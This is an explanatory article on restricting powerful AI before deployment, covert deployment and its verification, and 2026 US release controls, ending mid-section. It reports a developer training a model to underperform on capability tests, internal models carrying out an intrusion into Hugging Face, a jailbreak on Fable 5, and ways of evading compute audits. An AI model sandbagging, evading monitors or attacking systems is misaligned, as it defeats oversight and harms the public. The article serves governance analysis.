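# Restricting powerful AI systems before deployment, and the problem of detecting covert deployment

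## What counts as deploying an AI system, and when is a deployment covert?

Deploying an AI system means running it, once trained, to do real work. Some researchers, officials and AI companies want rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on deploying the most powerful systems, because they expect some of the possible harms to be irreversible. Such rules depend on knowing who is running which systems, but deployment can be hidden. A company can use a system internally without telling anyone, a state can run one in an undisclosed building, and a thief can run a stolen copy.

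### Training, weights and inference

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training produces the weights. In a language model, they start as random values. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, and usually further training on set tasks, the developer saves the weights as a file. Inference is the use of that file to respond to requests. Chips load the weights into memory, and the model produces its answer one fragment at a time without changing the weights. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as filters, standing instructions and the tools that let an "agent" write code or operate other programs.

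Training and inference use the same kinds of specialised chip, mostly in data centres. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy on one job, and developers usually wire them together in one place because the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. In inference, each copy of the model needs only the few chips that hold its weights, and copies in different buildings can answer separate requests.

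The usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ of them a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s working for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed therefore perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each fragment. A model with 100 billion weights therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a thousand fragments, or a page or two, which is less than a hundred-billionth of that training run. A public service with millions of users repeats this computation so often that it needs data centres of its own. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5.

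The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, reports that the computing power used to train the most capable models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "large-scale" for development or deployment that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, and their monitoring proposals mostly concern activity at that scale. They concede that a frontier model may not need to run at scale to be dangerous.

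### From internal use to open weights

A finished model can reach users in several ways, which differ in who holds the weights and how much access the developer can later withdraw.

| Stage | Who can use the system | Who holds the weights | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own software | The developer | It can stop the use at once |
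| Access for selected partners | Approved customers, testers or agencies | Usually the developer alone | It can withdraw access |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | The developer and its cloud provider | It can alter or withdraw the model, though not what users have already done with it |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing, for copies already made |

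A developer can skip stages, and usually keeps using a model internally after releasing it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how customers use the helper, while open weights let customers take it home. Anyone who has the weights can then train away the company's safeguards or bypass them.

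Internal deployment is the least familiar of these stages and probably the most consequential. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on its governance, opens with the prediction that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. Internal versions are often also less restricted. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) says that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read proprietary code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", so in that case internal use shapes the systems that the public will later receive.

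It can also affect people outside the company well before then. In the first days of December 2026, a series of warnings about encryption unsettled financial markets. Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers, though independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Two days later, US security agencies said several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. By the end of the week, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption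 that protects the internet. According to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026), the companies said the discoveries came from tests of unreleased models "in recent months". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

This episode involved no attack, and the markets moved because the companies and agencies chose to speak publicly. But the companies had the knowledge before the public knew it existed, and a developer with other intentions could have kept it secret and used it. An incident in July 2026 did involve an attack. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion into its infrastructure, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models, then in internal testing, had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott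 and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts the incident.

Both episodes began in testing, which makes deployment harder to define. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, where a system already does tasks that are valuable to its developer, from development, where it is not yet operational. But finding flaws in the internet's encryption is valuable work whether the developer calls it deployment or development. A rule that applies only once a system is deployed gives a developer some reason to keep calling a working system a test.

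### Three ways to hide a deployment

A deployment is covert when its operator hides it from someone who is entitled to know about it under a law or an agreement. Secrecy alone doesn't make a deployment covert, since companies keep most of their internal work confidential and may lawfully do so. The entitlement to know varies by jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper read the California and New York laws as asking large developers for regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and a 2025 federal bill as providing for enforcement only once a system leaves the company. The same unreported project could therefore breach a state's rules but count as merely private under the federal bill.

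The simplest kind is **undisclosed use by a known developer**. Suppose the law requires companies to notify a regulator before they start using a model above a certain capability level for real work. A company, Halden, finishes such a model in March and reports it as "under evaluation". From then until September, two thousand copies of it write Halden's software and plan the training of its successor. Halden's location and data centres are public knowledge, and only the use is hidden. Many of Halden's employees know about it, but the regulator and the public don't, and neither does any foreign government that relies on the regulator's word.

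Outsiders have little evidence to work with in a case like this. A released product leaves traces in user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals. They describe the result as circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Testing the company's public products would not help much, because those may run on a different model. Independent assessors can examine internal models if the company agrees, but a company with something to hide could refuse. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk assessment and received non-public facts about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

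In a **hidden project on undeclared computers**, both the location and the use are secret. For example, two rival states agree not to run AI systems that conduct cyber attacks autonomously, and each gives the other a list of its data centres. One of them then buys 3,000 chips through trading firms, installs them in a hall behind an aluminium smelter and runs the forbidden system there. The project is hidden from the rival state and any international inspectorate, while the government that should enforce the rule at home is the one breaking it. A private group could do the same, in which case it would also be deceiving its own government. Baker and colleagues base their monitoring scheme on this distinction between declared and undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, a monitor must account for all the computing done in known data centres and establish that no large hidden ones exist.

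The third possibility is **the use of copied or stolen weights**. For example, a contractor at an AI company could copy a weights file over several weeks through a backup account and sell it abroad, where the buyer runs it on rented servers under another name. The company may notice nothing, because it still has its own file and its service continues as before. In that case the developer, its regulator and its government are all unaware of the deployment, and the developer's honest reports about where the model is running are false. Even a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up only a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

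How likely it is depends on the developers' security. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 of a five-level scale drawn up by RAND, a research organisation. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* explains that defences at that level can deter criminals but may fail against a skilled state. It also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who made much the same assessment. Rosen added that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the companies' work.

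The three kinds can overlap, since someone who steals weights still needs chips to run them. Open-weight models can be obtained without theft. In its report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use such models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Use that is hard to track is not necessarily covert, because users have no general duty to disclose it. But if a later law or treaty restricted one of those models, every existing copy could be used for covert deployment.

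### Why act before deployment?

Most products are governed by a mix of testing before sale and liability afterwards, which makes the maker pay if the product injures someone. Liability works when the injured can find the maker, the maker can pay, and money can at least partly repair the damage. Advocates of restrictions before deployment doubt that these conditions would hold for the worst uses of AI. An epidemic started with a model's help could cost more than any company owns, and the operator of a stolen copy may never be found.

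METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public before its release, because outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model itself, working as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing before release makes more sense for cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the customer. METR also considers which steps a developer can reverse. Taking a model off a public service ends the risk from outside users of that service, and stopping internal use ends the risk from insiders. Stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, since the weights still exist, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and strong security for the weights before a developer builds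 anything more capable.

The opposing view is that most harms are found through release and can be corrected afterward. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued, as CBS News reported, that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to open-weight models. Some signatories sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run, which is a reason to be cautious about their motives but doesn't refute their argument.

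Kwon and Casper, who worry about internal use, provide some support for the same side. They write that companies often make real improvements when problems with released products become visible. If a restriction keeps a system from the public while its developer continues to use it, that scrutiny is lost and the internal risks remain. METR also objects to private testing by a few select organisations.

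The disagreement arises largely because people have different kinds of harm in mind. If a hosted chatbot gives bad tax advice, users will complain, and the developer can correct the model for every customer overnight. If the model's weights are open, the developer can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The case for acting early is therefore strong for open release and for abilities that could do great damage in a single use, and weak for the ordinary faults of a hosted service.

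### Verification and enforcement

Any restriction needs both verification and enforcement. Verification means finding out whether others are complying. Baker and colleagues describe it as an exchange between a "Prover", who tries to show compliance, perhaps falsely, and a "Verifier", who checks. Enforcement, which means stopping or penalising a violator, comes afterwards and often falls to a different body. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what states do with their nuclear material, but the agency has no army and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

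Verification and enforcement sometimes overlap. A chip built not to run unauthorised programs would do both at once. A state that refuses inspection may succeed in hiding the facts, but other states can presume the worst, as they do in nuclear matters, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. Verification also does not show whether the rule was a good one. Inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a model scored below the agreed limit on a test of dangerous knowledge, but the test might have missed the danger.

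Verification matters even before states sign an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether the others are complying, and they argue that an agreement's political prospects can depend on it. A government that holds back a powerful system while a rival secretly runs one accepts a disadvantage and gets nothing in return, so it may decline to take that risk.

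## What forms could a restriction before deployment take?

Restrictions on powerful AI systems differ mainly in the act they forbid. A rule may forbid building a system, running it, running it for certain purposes, or doing any of these too early or without permission. Most of the detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026 restrict training and research more than use. Several aim to prevent dangerous systems from being built, so that nobody has to police their use.

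### Non-use agreements

The parties to a non-use agreement jointly set its terms and promise not to use a technology at all. Some agreements also cover earlier steps, such as a proposed one on solar geoengineering that would restrict public funding and outdoor experiments. Others cover little beyond the finished product. The international protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids states to use or transfer such weapons, but doesn't prohibit testing them.

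For AI, the most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. The draft would bar parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also sets numerical limits on training, because nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce such a system.

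| Size of the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from specific exemptions |

The earlier example of running 10,000 H100s for 100 days would use 35 times the compute allowed by the main limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the limit.

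The draft sets its limits in FLOP because a monitor can connect them to hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. On 16 such chips, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week under optimistic assumptions and one of 10²⁴ FLOP takes two years. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore reach the lower threshold but would find the higher one impractical. An undeclared cluster above that size would be a breach whatever it was computing, and the parties would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was aimed at superintelligence.

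An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each member would have a veto. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and in urgent cases its director could change them immediately for 30 days.

The MIRI draft forbids the deployment of superintelligence in its first article but leaves people free to use existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. According to the commentary, stopping people from using these models would not be feasible, so the draft only restricts retraining them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before dangerous systems exist, because a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running would also require more invasive controls on inference. The draft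 is therefore much weaker once such a model exists. A model that could cause a catastrophe through cyber attacks may be near, since unreleased models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026.

The paper acknowledges that its plan would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks, and that people could keep today's applications. The first argument will not persuade readers who think the chance is a small fraction of that. The second applies whatever the level of risk, but it doesn't cover medicines or other discoveries that only a more capable system would have produced.

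### Pauses and their end conditions

A pause forbids an activity for a limited time, so its terms must specify what ends it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that set conditions instead of a duration. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

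Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for lifting their halt. Researchers would need a track record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They expect this might take decades. Someone would still have to judge whether the conditions had been met, and with a veto each, the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other had concluded that the danger was over.

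*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) combines a short pause with a long period of regulated development. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, presents the plan as a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The countries then stop all new training, probably using equipment that lets a monitor confirm that data centres are only running finished models.

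Once training resumes after long negotiations, the prohibitions would change. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the deal would prohibit explosive progress driven by automated AI research. Data centres that train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, would have to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those serving customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side's auditors would work in the other's declared data centres, and other auditors would track new chips from the factories. A breach could therefore be a training run at an undeclared site or the use of a secret method at a declared one.

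Plan A also describes a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S. According to Plan A, such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that someone would build superintelligence in secret. Plan A still treats Plan S as a serious option that might even be the better of the two.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing but contains no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification does not settle the dispute over relative power. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but they are also the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A shared fear of losing control of AI might outweigh that dispute, but the monitoring system would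 not create that fear.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if Plan A's deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. Someone who thinks an unrestricted race is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction would see little added risk in this. But if the risk was only 10 per cent, because scarce chips would have slowed everyone down, the plan could cause the explosion it aims to prevent. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each government would hold kill switches that could destroy the computing hardware its rival had added since the deal. Both governments would have to trust those switches not to fail or go off by mistake.

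Another dispute is over whether to publish research. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that open publication will spread an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and have China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replies that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could run many copies without the other's knowledge. Secrecy might keep the algorithm from private groups, but the two states with the largest hidden resources would still have it.

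### Licences and advance notice

A licence makes an act unlawful until an authority permits it. The MIRI draft uses this form for medium-sized training runs. A developer would have to submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the facility, would each have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could still order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. Starting without approval or using an unlisted method would be a breach.

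A deployment licence would work the same way but cover a particular model, place and purpose. If Halden, the imaginary company that wrote software with a model it had reported as "under evaluation", held a licence only for testing, it would breach the licence by using the model for another purpose, even though the model and the building matched the paperwork.

A licence needs a threshold, and thresholds go stale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. On that trend, after *t* years a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take

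10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP.

After five years this is about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which the draft requires even a report. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the result an access effect, in which more and more actors can reach a given performance. The same efficiency gains also let the largest developers reach higher performance.

Fixed thresholds can also end up covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above them will grow faster each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model dangerous enough to need a licence one year could fall below the threshold a few years later while being just as dangerous.

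LawAI, a legal research organisation, told California's AI policy working group that some threshold is necessary but that any threshold will become obsolete, so legislators should provide for updates. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes algorithms more efficient. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but argue that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept getting more efficient. Lowering the threshold would not make it possible to inspect computers that so many people own.

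Licensing can also favour existing developers over newcomers, because they already have models to sell and staff who know the procedure. A list of approved methods could also hold back the development of new ones. Exempting small training runs from licensing protects the ordinary work of universities and small firms, but does little for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Plan A addresses this problem more directly, because competitors could read the leading developers' methods.

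Advance notice is a milder restriction. A company must notify an authority and wait a set period before it starts. If the authority doesn't object in that time, the company may go ahead. The company breaches the rule if it starts early or leaves something important out of the notice. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, though it would also require approval.

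The nearest current proposal for internal deployment, the FRONTIER Act, has no waiting period. The bill has been before the US Congress since July 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes its reporting duties. A developer would have to publish how it reviews risk assessments when it decides to use a model internally, send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An official might learn of a risky internal use months after it began. A waiting period would let the official act first, but it would also delay every harmless use.

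### Staged access and company thresholds

Staged access limits a system to an approved group until the evidence supports a wider release. The developer usually decides when that is, although a law could give the decision to a regulator. Widening access too early would breach the restriction, as would an approved user sharing access with others.

Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI systems can attack critical computer networks that nobody has yet secured. The case for staged access is that it could shorten this period by letting defenders use the systems early. But everyone outside the first group has to wait for the benefits, while the developer's position grows stronger. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that a widening gap between internal and public models could give a company great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. Staged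 access also doesn't limit how the developer itself uses the system.

A company can promise that if tests show a model has reached a certain ability, it will not release the model, use it internally or develop it further until specified safeguards are in place. The company sets this threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Continuing without the safeguards would break the promise, but the company may be free to change the threshold.

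Such promises depend on honest measurement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a developer might train its model to underperform on the relevant tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Trusted assessments might also let companies make promises to one another, but if one company broke its promise, that could lead the rest to resume racing.

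### Pacing automated research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow AI research done by AI systems, but did not propose a limit on it.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan examined the letter's reasoning for the Institute for Progress. They found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of their research, though how much this would speed up progress remains uncertain. The claims that automation would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good response, rest more on qualitative argument. They also call the word "pacing" vague and define it in two parts. The government would first specify which automated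 research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to shift chips and staff to serving customers, developing applications, or researching safety and social resilience.

Under this definition, the chips stay in use and more people get access to existing systems, which addresses the objection about lost benefits. Fist and Khan think research could still advance much faster than today. But they specify neither the thresholds nor the incentives, so it isn't yet clear what would count as a breach. Fist and colleagues remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and for now they recommend preparatory measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared.

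The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government begin, if necessary, with a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The government could then limit the share of computing power that goes to research, or restrict which models may help with that research.

**Limits on the share of computing power.** In the group's example, a company must devote at least 70 per cent of its computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, has suggested a looser split of 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research and development. A company would break such a rule by exceeding its research share or disguising research as other work. For instance, it could pay a customer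 for training data generated with the company's own models, so the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable. Under the proposal, companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its products would then pay the whole cost but share the gain with competitors. However, companies would keep their best methods out of this work, which could make it less relevant to their real systems.

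*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would account for its use of computing power. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and, for inference, the model. AI tools and staff then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In the paper's example, capability research takes 66 per cent of computing power without pacing and 20 per cent with it, while the share serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

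They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies could mislabel research or do it on outside computers. They think further measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, the error would exceed the entire 5 per cent allowance in the AI Futures Project's example, though not a 20 per cent limit. Limiting the share of computing power used for research also doesn't limit the total amount. A company that increased its number of chips fivefold could do as much research with 20 per cent of them as it had once done with all of its chips.

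**Delays before internal use.** A deployment lag bars a company from using a new model for AI research until some months after its training ends. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months. Halden, which finished its model in March, could sell it to the public in April but could not use it to plan a successor until December. The public would get each model before it helped build the next one, which reverses the usual order. People would also have more time to find out whether a model tended to sabotage research or pass on its own goals to its successors.

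The group's modelling suggests that a lag slows progress less than share limits when capability is low and more when it is high, which is when the group thinks extra time is most valuable. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have less reason to object, since the rule would then impose little burden. But auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counted as AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety work would make the rule less burdensome but easier to evade. Dean and Larsen outline how the same accounting could verify a lag, with logs that link internal use of a model to the research jobs it launched.

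**A ceiling on risk.** In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees. Its example is a cap averaging 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. If three companies ran that risk for 17 months, the total risk would be about 40 per cent, since 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.60. The group calls its example figure enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In the same illustrative example, the assessors estimate a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development went ahead at full speed.

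Unlike a limit on computing power, a risk ceiling would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design. But it depends on assessors' judgements. Companies would press assessors to soften these judgements, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers limits on computing power more resistant to such abuse, because they apply equally to all frontier companies and corruption is easier to expose.

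### Those who stay outside

Any of these restrictions can help those who don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind but thinks it would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from the outputs of American models and from algorithms discovered in America, so an American pause would slow them too.

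The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a capable state, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. It thinks the United States should speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Both estimates are judgements, and under either one, a rule in one country gains a year or so at most.

An agreement between the two countries could last longer, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest competitor to catch up within a couple of years unless the rules applied everywhere. Their draft agreement would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out, and offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These terms might persuade most governments to join, but a government that joined and then cheated would have access to that infrastructure as well as an advantage over the members that complied.

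### What a monitor would have to verify

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists several things that monitors can verify now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power, its division between training and inference, and compliance with safety evaluations. These checks help most with a cap on training, because it limits a measurable quantity and training usually takes many chips working together for weeks. They help less with a ban on use, because monitors would have to know which model is running and for what purpose, and a few chips may be enough to break the ban.

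*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that knowing the total training FLOP, or how compute is split between training and inference, would not be enough to rule out covert development or deployment. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that would record data-centre network traffic so that monitors could check samples of it. In principle, this equipment could show that a site ran only approved models and avoided forbidden uses, but only where monitors had installed it.

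| Form of restriction | What a monitor must verify | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | No run exceeds the limit | Number and speed of chips, running times, records of large clusters |
| Non-use agreement | Nobody runs the forbidden system, even on a few chips | Identity of the models in use, searches for hidden sites, control of copied weights |
| Pause | The forbidden activity has stopped, and the end condition is still unmet | Evidence for the activity in question, plus agreed tests of the end condition |
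| Licence | Each model, place and purpose matches a permission | Comparison of actual use with the licence |
| Notice with a waiting period | Use did not start early, and the notice was complete | Dated usage logs, interviews with staff |
| Staged access | Only approved users have the system | Account records, security of the weights |
| Company threshold | The model's real abilities, and what the company did after reaching the threshold | Independent tests of internal models, records of safeguards |
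| Delay before internal use | When training ended, and which model did which research | Model and job logs, samples of the model's work |
| Limit on research share | How much computing power went to each purpose | A complete count of chips, classified job logs, outside audit |

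## What have governments and companies restricted so far?

At the start of June 2026, the United States government had almost no say over the release of AI models. By the end of the month, it was approving each customer of one model. It did this through orders and requests, without a new statute. The European Union, California, New York and China have written general rules, and AI companies have set their own limits. Most of these measures apply when a developer offers a model to someone else, and they vary in how far they cover the developer's own use.

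### The American release controls

In early April, Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Anthropic stressed that the model could be dangerous in cyber attacks and planned a gradual release. Outside organisations found part of this warning justified, and the government took notice.

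President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A classified benchmark would measure a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide whether they made it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

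The 30 days would therefore come before the first outside partners received the model, possibly well before the public did. The framework does not limit what a developer does with a model it does not yet plan to share. A company could ask for a ruling on a model still under development, but it could also use that model internally for a year without asking. The order also disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence for new models.

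Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government used a different power. Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a newly launched model that gave the public Mythos's capabilities with added safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. It barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States.

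Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, which it said was the only way to ensure compliance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality. The directive also applied inside Anthropic, but it restricted people by citizenship and did not limit the work they could do, so an American employee could still have used Mythos 5 to design its successor.

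The company and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such findings would halt almost every new release in the industry. It supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and the government did not publish its evidence.

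Access returned in stages. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for selected users on 26 June. About 100 American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to recognise the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company also promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, Fortune (2026) reported.

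By late June the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during a preview. According to The Decoder, the request came out of talks with two White House offices, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then warned OpenAI not to proceed until more agencies had agreed. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after Altman's announcement.

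Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay, calls the result a compulsory licensing system under a voluntary name. It mainly objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify, so any request for general release would be refused until a standard existed. GPT-5.6 was released two weeks later, which shows that the answer could change quickly, but not whether a standard was the reason. The essay carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of OpenAI, whose model was one of those affected. But its description still held in December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

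### From the White House Accord to Congress

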